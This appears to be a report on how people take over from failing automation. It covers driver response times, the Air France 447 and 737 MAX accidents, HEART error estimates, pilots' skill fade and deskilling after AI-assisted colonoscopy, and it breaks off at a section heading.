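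Small experiments can easily miss the slowest responses. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had about 20 participants. If 2 per cent of responses are dangerously slow, a study that records one takeover from each of 20 people has a two-in-three chance of seeing none of them. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also noted that individual drivers in their own meta-analysis could have taken much longer than the mean times, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

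Giving every driver a very long warning doesn't fully solve the problem, even when the car can detect a problem early enough to do so. Liang and colleagues conclude from 100 articles that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the driver's takeover time, but get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues would rather have the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. This is harder than setting one minimum for every car, as a regulator might, and it depends on how predictable the driver is.

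### When the steering fails without warning

After a silent failure, the driver's response time also includes the time it takes to notice the problem. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues studied this in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), using a driving simulator at the University of Leeds and 20 young adults. In each 15-second trial, an automated car followed a bend at about 18 mph while the participant kept their hands loosely on the wheel. Several seconds in, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

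Mole and colleagues graded each failure by how long the car would take to leave its lane if the driver did nothing. In the most severe failure, the car went straight instead of turning, and the driver had 2.23 seconds. In the gentlest ones, the car would have taken more than 9 seconds to leave its lane, and in one case nearly 20. During half of the trials, participants also did a listening task that occupied their minds without drawing their eyes from the road. They heard a stream of letters and had to press a button at each target letter and keep count.

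Participants with no extra task had, on average, about 0.33 + 0.36F seconds left when they took over, where F is the number of seconds available at the start of the failure. In the most severe failure, they therefore acted after about 1.1 seconds, with 1.1 seconds to spare. With 9.55 seconds available, they acted after about 5.8 seconds, with 3.8 to spare. Each additional second available added only about a third of a second to their margin, because they took longer to respond. Mole and colleagues suggest that people add up the visible error over time and act once the total is large enough, which takes longer when the drift is slight.

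The listening task reduced the margin at takeover by about 0.1 seconds and made responses roughly 10 per cent more variable. It also weakened the first steering correction, with participants turning the wheel about 12 per cent less for the same remaining margin. A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues had found that purely auditory tasks made little difference to takeover time. Mole and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis pooled many different tasks and situations, whereas their experiment repeated one situation many times under close control and so could detect a smaller effect.

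In the study by Mole and colleagues, all the participants took over before the car reached the edge of the lane. In nine trials (0.25 per cent), the car still left the road after the person had resumed control. If the researchers had measured only whether people took over in time, they would have missed these failures.

To estimate what would happen with other drivers, the researchers simulated a large population with the same variation and counted a takeover as unsafe if less than half a second remained. They predicted that, with 2 seconds available, 1.3 per cent of failures would end with the car out of its lane. Mental load raised the prediction to 4.4 per cent. For gradual failures, with more than 4 seconds available, the predictions were about 0.5 per cent without mental load and about 1.5 per cent with it.

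Mole and colleagues consider these rates a best case. Participants knew that a failure was coming in every trial, there was no traffic, and they had little to look at except the road. To allow for surprise, the researchers added a delay of 1 second, which is about how much slower people are in their first takeover than in their second. They applied it to a car that stops turning on a bend. The car leaves the lane after 1.6 seconds on a typical rural bend at 60 mph, and after 2.7 seconds on a motorway bend at 70 mph. In both cases the predicted rate rose above 75 per cent, because the average driver would have had only about 0.9 or 1.3 seconds left at takeover and the delay uses up nearly all of that. The delay accounts only for lost time, and a startled driver may also act badly.

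The prediction covers shorter times and higher speeds than the experiment, in which every failure left participants at least 2.23 seconds and no one travelled faster than 18 mph. The simulator also lacked motion and engine noise, which might have helped people detect the drift sooner. The steep rise in risk as time runs short is more credible than any single percentage.

In the experiment, about 61 per cent of the variation in the margin at takeover came from differences between responses by the same person, and only about 35 per cent from differences between people. Most of the slowest responses therefore came from ordinary drivers on a slow attempt, rather than from a group of slow drivers whom a car could identify and give more time.

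### Half a second of warning

Designers of production cars have to choose how much warning to give the driver, just as experimenters do in simulator studies. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drove Level 2 cars from two manufacturers into bends and towards stationary obstacles on a closed track in Chengdu. On a bend with a radius of 250 metres, both cars stayed in their lane at 60 km/h but drifted out at 120 km/h. When a car left its lane, the lane-departure warning came on average 0.56 seconds beforehand in one car and 0.47 seconds in the other. Lane keeping switched off whenever the warning sounded. Neither car issued a takeover request in any test.

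In the lognormal example, fewer than 1 driver in 500 would act within 0.56 seconds. A car that leaves its lane won't necessarily crash, and a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road rather than wait for a warning. But a driver who does wait will get the warning too late to use it. Some obstacles triggered no warning. Neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, and the test driver had to intervene.

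Li and colleagues had based the tests on real crashes. In October 2022 a car with its driver-assistance system on took a motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down. The system stopped steering 2.4 seconds before the collision and switched off completely 0.65 seconds later, without a warning. The driver braked and steered 1.65 seconds after the steering stopped, well under the average response time in the meta-analysis, but only 0.75 seconds before the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

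The paper recommends that drivers have at least 4.12 seconds for braking and 1.87 seconds for steering, but Li and colleagues did not measure either figure as a takeover time. The braking figure adds the meta-analysis average of 2.72 seconds to the 1.40 seconds that their test drivers typically had left when they intervened. A minimum based on an average response time leaves out the slow drivers it is supposed to protect, and in the lognormal example about 43 per cent of people take longer than 2.72 seconds. The steering figure adds the same 1.40 seconds to the half-second or so of warning that the cars happened to give, so it includes no time for an ordinary driver to respond.

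### How much the machine had been doing

How ready a person is to take over depends on what they were doing in the task beforehand. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, gave participants different amounts of help. After the program failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions than people who had worked without it. They could still report the basic facts of the situation but understood less of what those facts meant. These effects were smaller for people who had kept some control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out.

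A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when they returned to manual control. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall. These declines seemed most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. With less automation than that, a person still has to make each decision and therefore has to follow the situation.

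*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sides of that boundary in a simulated air traffic control task. In the task, 204 undergraduates had to stop aircraft from passing too close to each other. For half of them, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant decided which pairs were in danger and changed one aircraft's altitude. For the other half, the automation found the conflicts and changed the altitude itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, which participants had to find and resolve on their own.

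Participants with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they were not significantly less likely to resolve them. Whether the delay matters depends on how much time is available. An air traffic controller may have minutes to separate two aircraft, whereas a driver on a bend has a second or two. The group that made its own decisions raised more false alarms and did not report a clearly higher workload.

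Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they can't say whether its loss caused the delay. The people with highlighting also resolved conflicts by hand throughout the session, while the others rarely had to, so recent practice may explain part of the difference. Trust is another possible cause, since participants trusted the higher degree of automation more. But the experiment did not reproduce the same researchers' earlier finding that participants responded more slowly after their trust had risen. Across both groups of participants, people were more likely to catch a missed conflict when their trust was above their own average, and less likely when their workload or fatigue was above average.

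Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested the trade-off with professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulation and did not find it. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not hold in complex workplaces. Trained operators know their plant from years of experience, work in crews, and have many sources of information besides the automated function. Any of these could keep them informed while a machine does part of the job.

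Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and their co-authors replied in 2020 that the study was not a proper test. They argued that it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed situation awareness badly and may have had too few participants to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off.

The reply gives good reasons not to treat the control-room study as a refutation, but it offers no evidence that the effect occurs in control rooms. The positive results come largely from people with little experience of the task, working with automation that fails far more often than an industrial system would. In the air traffic experiment, the automation missed one conflict in five. An operator whose automation fails once in several years has less reason to keep checking it, which could lengthen the delay, while expertise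 could shorten it. None of these experiments measured both influences together, so a control-room designer has good reason to test for the trade-off but no reliable estimate of its size.

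## What surprise, stress and time pressure do to the response

Outside the laboratory, a failure interrupts other work, often sets off several alarms at once, and may kill people if the operator mishandles it. Pilots and accident reports tend to use "startle" for three different reactions to such a failure, which last for different lengths of time and impair the operator in different ways.

### Startle, surprise and stress

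*Startle* is a reflex. A bang or a jolt makes the muscles of the face and neck contract, stops whatever the person was doing and pulls their attention to the source. In laboratory work for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Richard Thackray found that sudden loud noises badly disrupted manual control for one to three seconds, and that people processed information less well for 30 to 60 seconds. In more recent experiments, startle briefly impaired thinking in some cases and had almost no effect in others, and startled people sometimes did better when they were already under heavy mental load.

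*Surprise* happens when events contradict what a person expected, with or without a noise. Lightning and turbulence in a storm can startle pilots without surprising them, according to Inside Science, a science news service. An autopilot that suddenly switches off can both startle and surprise them. A fuel reading that slowly drifts away from the plan surprises a crew without startling anyone.

Surprise is normally useful because it prompts people to revise their understanding of the situation, which psychologists call a *frame*. But according to Landman, Groen and colleagues in *Keep Calm and Reframe*, stress can severely impair this revision, and even a minor surprise can lead pilots to respond by reflex instead of analysing the situation. Attention also narrows. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* describes how surprised people look for evidence that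 confirms their mistaken frame instead of looking for new information. Conflicting or ambiguous signs make the frame harder to replace.

*Stress* lasts as long as the person feels threatened. It narrows attention and makes knowledge harder to recall, so people fall back on simple, well-practised rules. This helps if the practised action is the right one, but time pressure leaves less opportunity to notice if it isn't. A startled operator may recover in a few seconds without help, but a surprised one needs information that explains what has happened, and stress makes that information harder to use.

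### The same failure with and without warning

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they usually know which one is coming. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) summarises a 2013 study that tested what difference this makes. Steve Casner, a NASA research psychologist, and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 airline pilots three events that every airline pilot has to practise: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each event both in the form used in training and in less predictable circumstances, as it might occur on a flight.

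The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in their familiar form, so they clearly knew the procedures. Their responses were less appropriate and varied widely from pilot to pilot when the events came unexpectedly. Casner and his co-authors concluded that routine training gives pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in recognising when to use it.

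Annemarie Landman and other researchers in the Netherlands isolated the effect of surprise on a single manoeuvre, stall recovery. They had 20 airline pilots practise it in a moving simulator and then recover from two stalls, one they expected and one they did not. When the stall surprised them, the pilots had more trouble following the recovery steps they had just practised.

Both samples are small. The experiments probably also understate the effect of a real surprise, because pilots expect some kind of trouble in a simulator. The pilots had also been trained in predictable sessions. Gardini, Chiavelli and colleagues (2022) accept that training may improve responses to unexpected events, but warn that surprised pilots may still fail to recognise what is happening. The later section on practice covers whether unpredictable training works better.

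### Air France 447: a second to take over, four minutes without an explanation

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French civil aviation safety investigator, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the speed on the left-hand display soon fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight-control computers switched to a mode without stall protection. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover.

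The co-pilot who was flying had an excellent takeover time, announcing almost at once that he had the controls. But he then moved the stick from side to side nearly as far as it would go and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The BEA calculated that if he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left and stayed at nearly the same height. Instead it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

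Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The co-pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died. The initial icing had made each airspeed display wrong for about a minute at most.

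Startle can explain only the beginning of this sequence. The BEA attributes the first violent pull to startle and emotional shock, but finds it harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling. He may have been absorbed in controlling the roll, or acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. He may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. The wind noise and the shaking of the airframe could have given him that impression, and the screen listing the failures showed a maximum speed but no minimum. The co-pilots had learned in training to associate shaking with both excessive speed and an approaching stall, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

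The cockpit displays and alarms gave the pilots little help in correcting a mistaken understanding of the situation. No message showed that the airspeed readings disagreed. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows pilots where to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, and for part of the time it indicated a climb. Whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, could therefore bring the warning back. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling up again, and the warning stopped.

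Some of the causes lay outside the cockpit. Neither co-pilot had practised hand flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, and the report treats the resulting skill gap as a general weakness of airline training. The captain had gone to rest without leaving clear instructions for crossing the storm zone. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes iced up, and the airline had fitted the replacement model to the first of its aircraft two days before the accident.

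The aircraft's certification also assumed that a crew who lost airspeed information would steady the aircraft, diagnose the problem quickly and apply the procedure. The loss was therefore classed as a "major" failure, the second-lowest of four grades of severity. The BEA found that this assumption did not hold in the accident. It pointed out that a crew who cannot control the flight path also lose the time and attention they need for the diagnosis, so both expected defences fail together.

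### The 737 MAX and the pilot in the safety assessment

Boeing gave the same grade, for similar reasons, to a failure of the software behind the two 737 MAX accidents. The software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when either of two sensors showed the wing at too steep an angle to the air. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

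According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing expected pilots to readily recognise the unwanted movement of the tail surface, counter it at once with the controls and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure includes switching off the electric motor that moves the tail surface and then adjusting the surface by hand. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a response of this kind. Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but engineers produced the tail movement directly and did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause it. The test pilots saw the nose go down and the trim wheel turn with the tail surface, and felt the control column grow heavier, but had no other alerts to deal with.

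A faulty sensor caused several problems on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the automated system MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few, when their corrections were not enough. All 189 people on board died.

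On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced similar alerts. They discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them, as the procedure required. But the tail was still set to push the nose down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows the electric motor responding again about half a minute before the crash, which suggests that the switches were no longer set to cut-out. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had thought of the right procedure, but the safety assessment assumed that a crew would act before the forces became so heavy.

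The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response. Alerts compete for attention, so a warning designed to be impossible to miss can keep pilots from noticing the symptom that matters. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers assess every alert that a failure could produce, and to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It also wanted aircraft systems that tell a crew which action to take first.

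The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the document does not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. Indonesia's final report on flight 610 later added other causes: a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, and the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on that aircraft. It also faulted the crew's coordination. Better handling might have saved either flight, but the design left two ordinary crews to compensate for a single faulty sensor.

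### Putting a number on human error

In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the aviation industry warned that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design. Other industries already used methods meant to do this. One of the best known is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the British specialist Jeremy Williams published in the 1980s and analysts have used widely in nuclear power.

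An analyst first matches the task to one of a short list of generic tasks, each with a nominal probability of error under good conditions. The analyst then picks out the conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a published multiplier, m, for its maximum effect, and the analyst judges what share of that effect, p, applies in the case at hand, from 0 to 1:

error probability = nominal value × [(m₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

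HEART assigns a nominal error probability of 0.003, or 3 errors in 1,000 attempts, to an operator restoring a system to a safe state by following a procedure with some checking. It multiplies that probability by up to 17 when the operator is unfamiliar with a rare or new situation, and by up to 11 when there is too little time to detect and correct errors. If each condition applies at half its full effect, the multipliers are (17 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 9 and (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. The error probability is then 0.003 × 9 × 6 ≈ 0.16, or about one in six.

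HEART's tables also give a range for each nominal value, and the range for this task is 0.0008 to 0.007. Small changes in the analyst's judgement add to that uncertainty.

| Nominal value | Share of each condition's effect | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 0.003 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.0008 (low end) | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.007 (high end) | 0.7 | 0.68 |

Two careful analysts who disagree only about how strongly the conditions apply could therefore reach answers that differ by a factor of more than 30. They might also choose different generic tasks. An emergency that calls for diagnosis looks more like HEART's "complex task requiring high level of comprehension and skill", which has a nominal value of 0.16. With the same two conditions at half effect, the formula gives 8.6, which is impossible for a probability. Analysts cap such results at 1, but getting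 a result above 1 shows that the multipliers do not describe how errors accumulate.

The numbers also have a weak empirical basis. Williams drew them from the human-factors literature of the time, but his original papers did not show in detail how he derived each multiplier from the experiments. Many of those experiments varied one condition in a laboratory task, so they give little support for multiplying the effects of several conditions together. Doing so assumes, for example, that time pressure increases a beginner's errors by the same factor as an expert's. Unfamiliarity and lack of time also overlap, because an operator who doesn't recognise a situation needs longer to deal with it.

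The main test of HEART's accuracy came in the 1990s, when Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 assessors to use HEART or one of two similar methods to estimate error rates that the researchers already knew from records. About 72 per cent of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to separate rare errors from common ones, but even if an estimate of 0.16 is within a factor of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.016 to 1, which is certain failure.

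HEART is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting accidents. In the example, giving the operator enough time cuts the estimate from 16 per cent to 2.7 per cent, and making the situation familiar instead cuts it to 1.8 per cent. Those two results are far too close to show which remedy is better, but both are much better than leaving the operator hurried and unprepared. Even a crude estimate like this would have been a reason to doubt an assumption that pilots respond promptly and correctly every time.

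### Saves that leave little trace

Crews can fail to follow a procedure and still keep the aircraft safe. The BEA studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. It found no sign that any of the crews had applied the required procedure, and four did not identify the problem. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits. Using basic flying skill, the crews mostly held a steady attitude or descended a little until the readings returned, and later reconnected the autopilot.

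In 2003, icing disconnected the autopilot on a TAM A330, and both pilots pulled the nose up, one as far as the stick would go. Their first reaction was just as violent as the co-pilot's on Air France 447. The stall warning sounded several times, but they responded by pushing the nose down, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The difference in outcome therefore came from how the pilots responded to the warnings.

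The crew of US Airways flight 1549 had less time than the Air France pilots. In January 2009 their Airbus lost nearly all thrust after hitting geese over New York, and they landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived. The crew must have been startled and very stressed, but the cause was obvious and all the signs were consistent with it. One flight can't establish a rule, but this one fits Landman and colleagues' account, in which the hardest part is working out what has happened.

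A NASA team led by Jon Holbrook tried to estimate how often crews succeed. Observers on ordinary airline flights had found that crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five. The team applied this rate to ten years of departures and estimated that there were more than 150,000 successful responses for every accident attributed to human error. Most of those malfunctions were probably minor and would not have caused a crash anyway, so the ratio greatly overstates the number of accidents that pilots prevented. It still shows that little of pilots' work appears in accident reports.

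Underreporting of successful recoveries can make crews look much less reliable than they are. Suppose that crews face 1,000 dangerous failures and save 950 of the flights, and that investigators hear about all 50 crashes but only 5 per cent of the saves. Their files would contain 50 crashes and about 48 saves, so crews who succeed 95 per cent of the time would appear to succeed about half the time. The BEA's 13 flights have a similar limitation. It could study only events with enough recorded information, so 13 safe outcomes and one crash do not show how often crews cope.

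Poor records of incidents that crews handled safely also hide design faults. The BEA found that crews' incident reports were often too vague for safety staff to use, and that cockpit recordings were seldom available afterwards. Because the earlier airspeed failures had ended safely, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators believed that the existing procedure controlled the risk, and did not notice that crews were not using it.

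A different crew had saved the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the accident, when they met the same faulty reading, shaking column and nose-down movements. They noticed what the tail was doing, turned the electric motor off, and turned it on again to check. They then turned it off again and trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light. According to Indonesia's final report, neither the shaking column nor the procedure the crew had used was recorded in the aircraft's log, and the next crew took off the following morning without that information.

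## How skills fade when automation does the work

Writers on automation often use "deskilling" for three different problems: a person never learned a skill, lost it through disuse, or still has it but no longer trusts it enough to use it. The co-pilots of Air France 447 are an example of the first, because they had never practised hand flying at high altitude and so could not have lost that skill through years of watching an autopilot.

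Faded skills, missing training and lost confidence need different remedies. An operator whose skills have faded needs refresher practice, and one who never learned the task needs the training that the automation replaced. A pilot who has lost confidence may fly well when an examiner switches the autopilot off, but on a real flight may leave a doubtful autopilot on because taking over feels riskier. Operators can also stay confident after their skills fade, and then they see little reason to ask for practice.

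Researchers have studied confidence the least. In the best-known experiments in aviation and medicine, participants had to work without automation and were scored on the results, so these experiments can't show who would have chosen to use it.

### Which skills fade fastest

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises a 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues of how people lose skills they do not use. Skill at cognitive tasks and at tasks that demand accuracy faded faster than skill at physical ones. Later research on safety-critical jobs found that retention also depends on initial training, refresher practice and task complexity.

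Flying on instruments combines physical and cognitive skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them after four months without flying. Pilots who had thoroughly learned to scan the instruments and handle the controls could still do both. But they had become much worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, tracking which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

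Feedback may explain part of the difference. A pilot who lets the nose drop sees it on the instruments and corrects it, but nothing in the cockpit reminds a pilot who forgets to retune a radio. This is a problem for fallback operators because fault diagnosis is one of the skills that fade quickly.

Airline pilots, however, spend hundreds of hours a year in the cockpit, without four-month breaks from flying. They can sometimes switch the automation off, and their procedures require them to check its work. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether this is enough to keep their skills from fading.

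### Sixteen airline pilots without their usual help

The volunteers were seven captains and nine first officers who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly on basic instruments early in their careers. Eleven still flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but only two also switched off the flight director, so most still had its steering bars to follow. None practised navigating by radio beacon, which had been replaced by the flight management computer, a system that stores the whole route and guides the aircraft from one point to the next.

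In a 747 simulator, each volunteer pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. The researchers took away the autopilot, the flight director and, in a separate part of the test, the flight management computer. A working 747 pilot sat in the other seat and did what the volunteer asked, but did not point out mistakes.

| Task | Significant errors |
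|---|---|
| Hold course on arrival, without autopilot or flight director | 1 of 48 |
| Hold altitude on arrival, same conditions | 5 of 48 |
| Hold speed on arrival, same conditions | 7 of 48 |
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

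With all the automation on, the pilots missed one altitude and four speeds on arrival, which was not a statistically significant difference from hand flying. Hand flying was less accurate during the busy missed approach, where pilots in one of the two hand-flying conditions strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

The pilots made navigation errors because they lost track of the flight, not because they forgot which buttons to press. Nearly all of them could work the beacon equipment. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Another four did not set the approach course printed on the chart, and flew at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they should have turned away. Only one pilot finished the exercise without a navigation error.

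The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| False airspeed on every display | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

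Unlike the radar operators, who had trouble staying vigilant, almost all of these pilots noticed that something was wrong. Their trouble came after that. In the first two faults, a correct instrument was available elsewhere in the cockpit, but about a third of the pilots did not visibly consult it. All five who ignored the other altimeters left their assigned altitude.

The third fault resembled the one on Air France 447. When the stall warning first sounded, 14 of the 16 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning four or more times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots whose airlines gave some practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

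When an experimenter asked what they were thinking about, the pilots reported something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the flight management computer and 5 per cent of the time without it. Pilots who reported more of these unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). The thoughts had no clear relation to errors in hand flying.

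Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they follow the automation's work closely, and lose them if they "set it and forget it". Paying attention on ordinary flights would then be a form of practice. The correlations offer limited support for this, because with 16 pilots a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who daydream may also be less careful for reasons unrelated to automation.

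A larger gap is that nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks earlier in their careers, so Casner and colleagues inferred decay from the pilots' reports of strong early training and little recent practice. The study also had no comparison group of equally experienced pilots who still navigated by beacon every week.

### Recent practice and the survival of hand skills

The finding that hand-flying skills survive depends partly on what counts as an error. Casner and colleagues recorded a deviation only when a pilot was more than 10 knots or 300 feet off target, or had pushed the course needle to the end of its scale, so a pilot could fly much less smoothly than before and still score perfectly.

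Studies have linked pilots' manual flying skill to recent practice. In 2010 Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Casner and colleagues interpreted that result as "rustiness", with few errors large enough to matter operationally. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. According to Gan and Gan, recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

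That second result counts against the idea that a well-learned skill lasts without practice. If it did, a pilot's thousands of past hours should have protected the skill more than the previous few weeks of flying. The result also helps explain why Casner and colleagues found no significant effect of recent practice on arrivals and approaches, since a sample of 16 can easily miss a moderate effect that shows up among 126.

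Neither study of recent practice shows that automation caused the difference. Pilots who fly by hand more often may do so because they are good at it, or because their routes and airlines differ in other ways. The results do suggest that pilots keep enough skill for a calm arrival but have less margin in a busy missed approach or when taking over from the automation. Regulators require a minimum amount of recent flying partly for this reason.

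### Fewer adenomas found when the AI was off

A more direct before-and-after test comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

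*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. As part of a separate trial, the clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the clinics introduced the AI.

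Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). After it was introduced, on days when they worked without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

Because the AI was switched on and off by date, doctors could not reserve it for particular patients, which made AI days and non-AI days fairly comparable. But the headline result compares the first period with the second, and switching by date did not make those periods comparable.

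The clinics had also become busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the second figure excludes the first 100 at each clinic after the AI arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, thought this increase in workload might explain the lower detection rate (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues list the increase among their study's limitations. They had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when most of the inspection takes place, so they could not check whether busier doctors had hurried.

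The results from days when the AI was on are also hard to explain by a simple loss of skill. The detection rate on those days was 25.3 per cent, below the clinics' rate of 28.4 per cent before they had the AI. In earlier randomised trials, such systems had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, detection with the AI should have at least matched the old rate. Different patients or a faster pace, however, would have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

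Budzyń and colleagues also suggest, from the same figures, that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided groups had already come to rely on it. The gap between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent is small enough to be due to chance, so we can't use it to choose between these explanations.

The fall also varied a great deal between clinics.

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in percentage points |
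|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest drops. They may have had more skill to lose, or their first three months may have been unusually good, in which case their rates would have fallen anyway. This second effect, *regression to the mean*, is a better explanation for the differences between clinics than for the drop at all four. Without clinic 3, the overall rate drops from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold.

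### Lost skill or less effort

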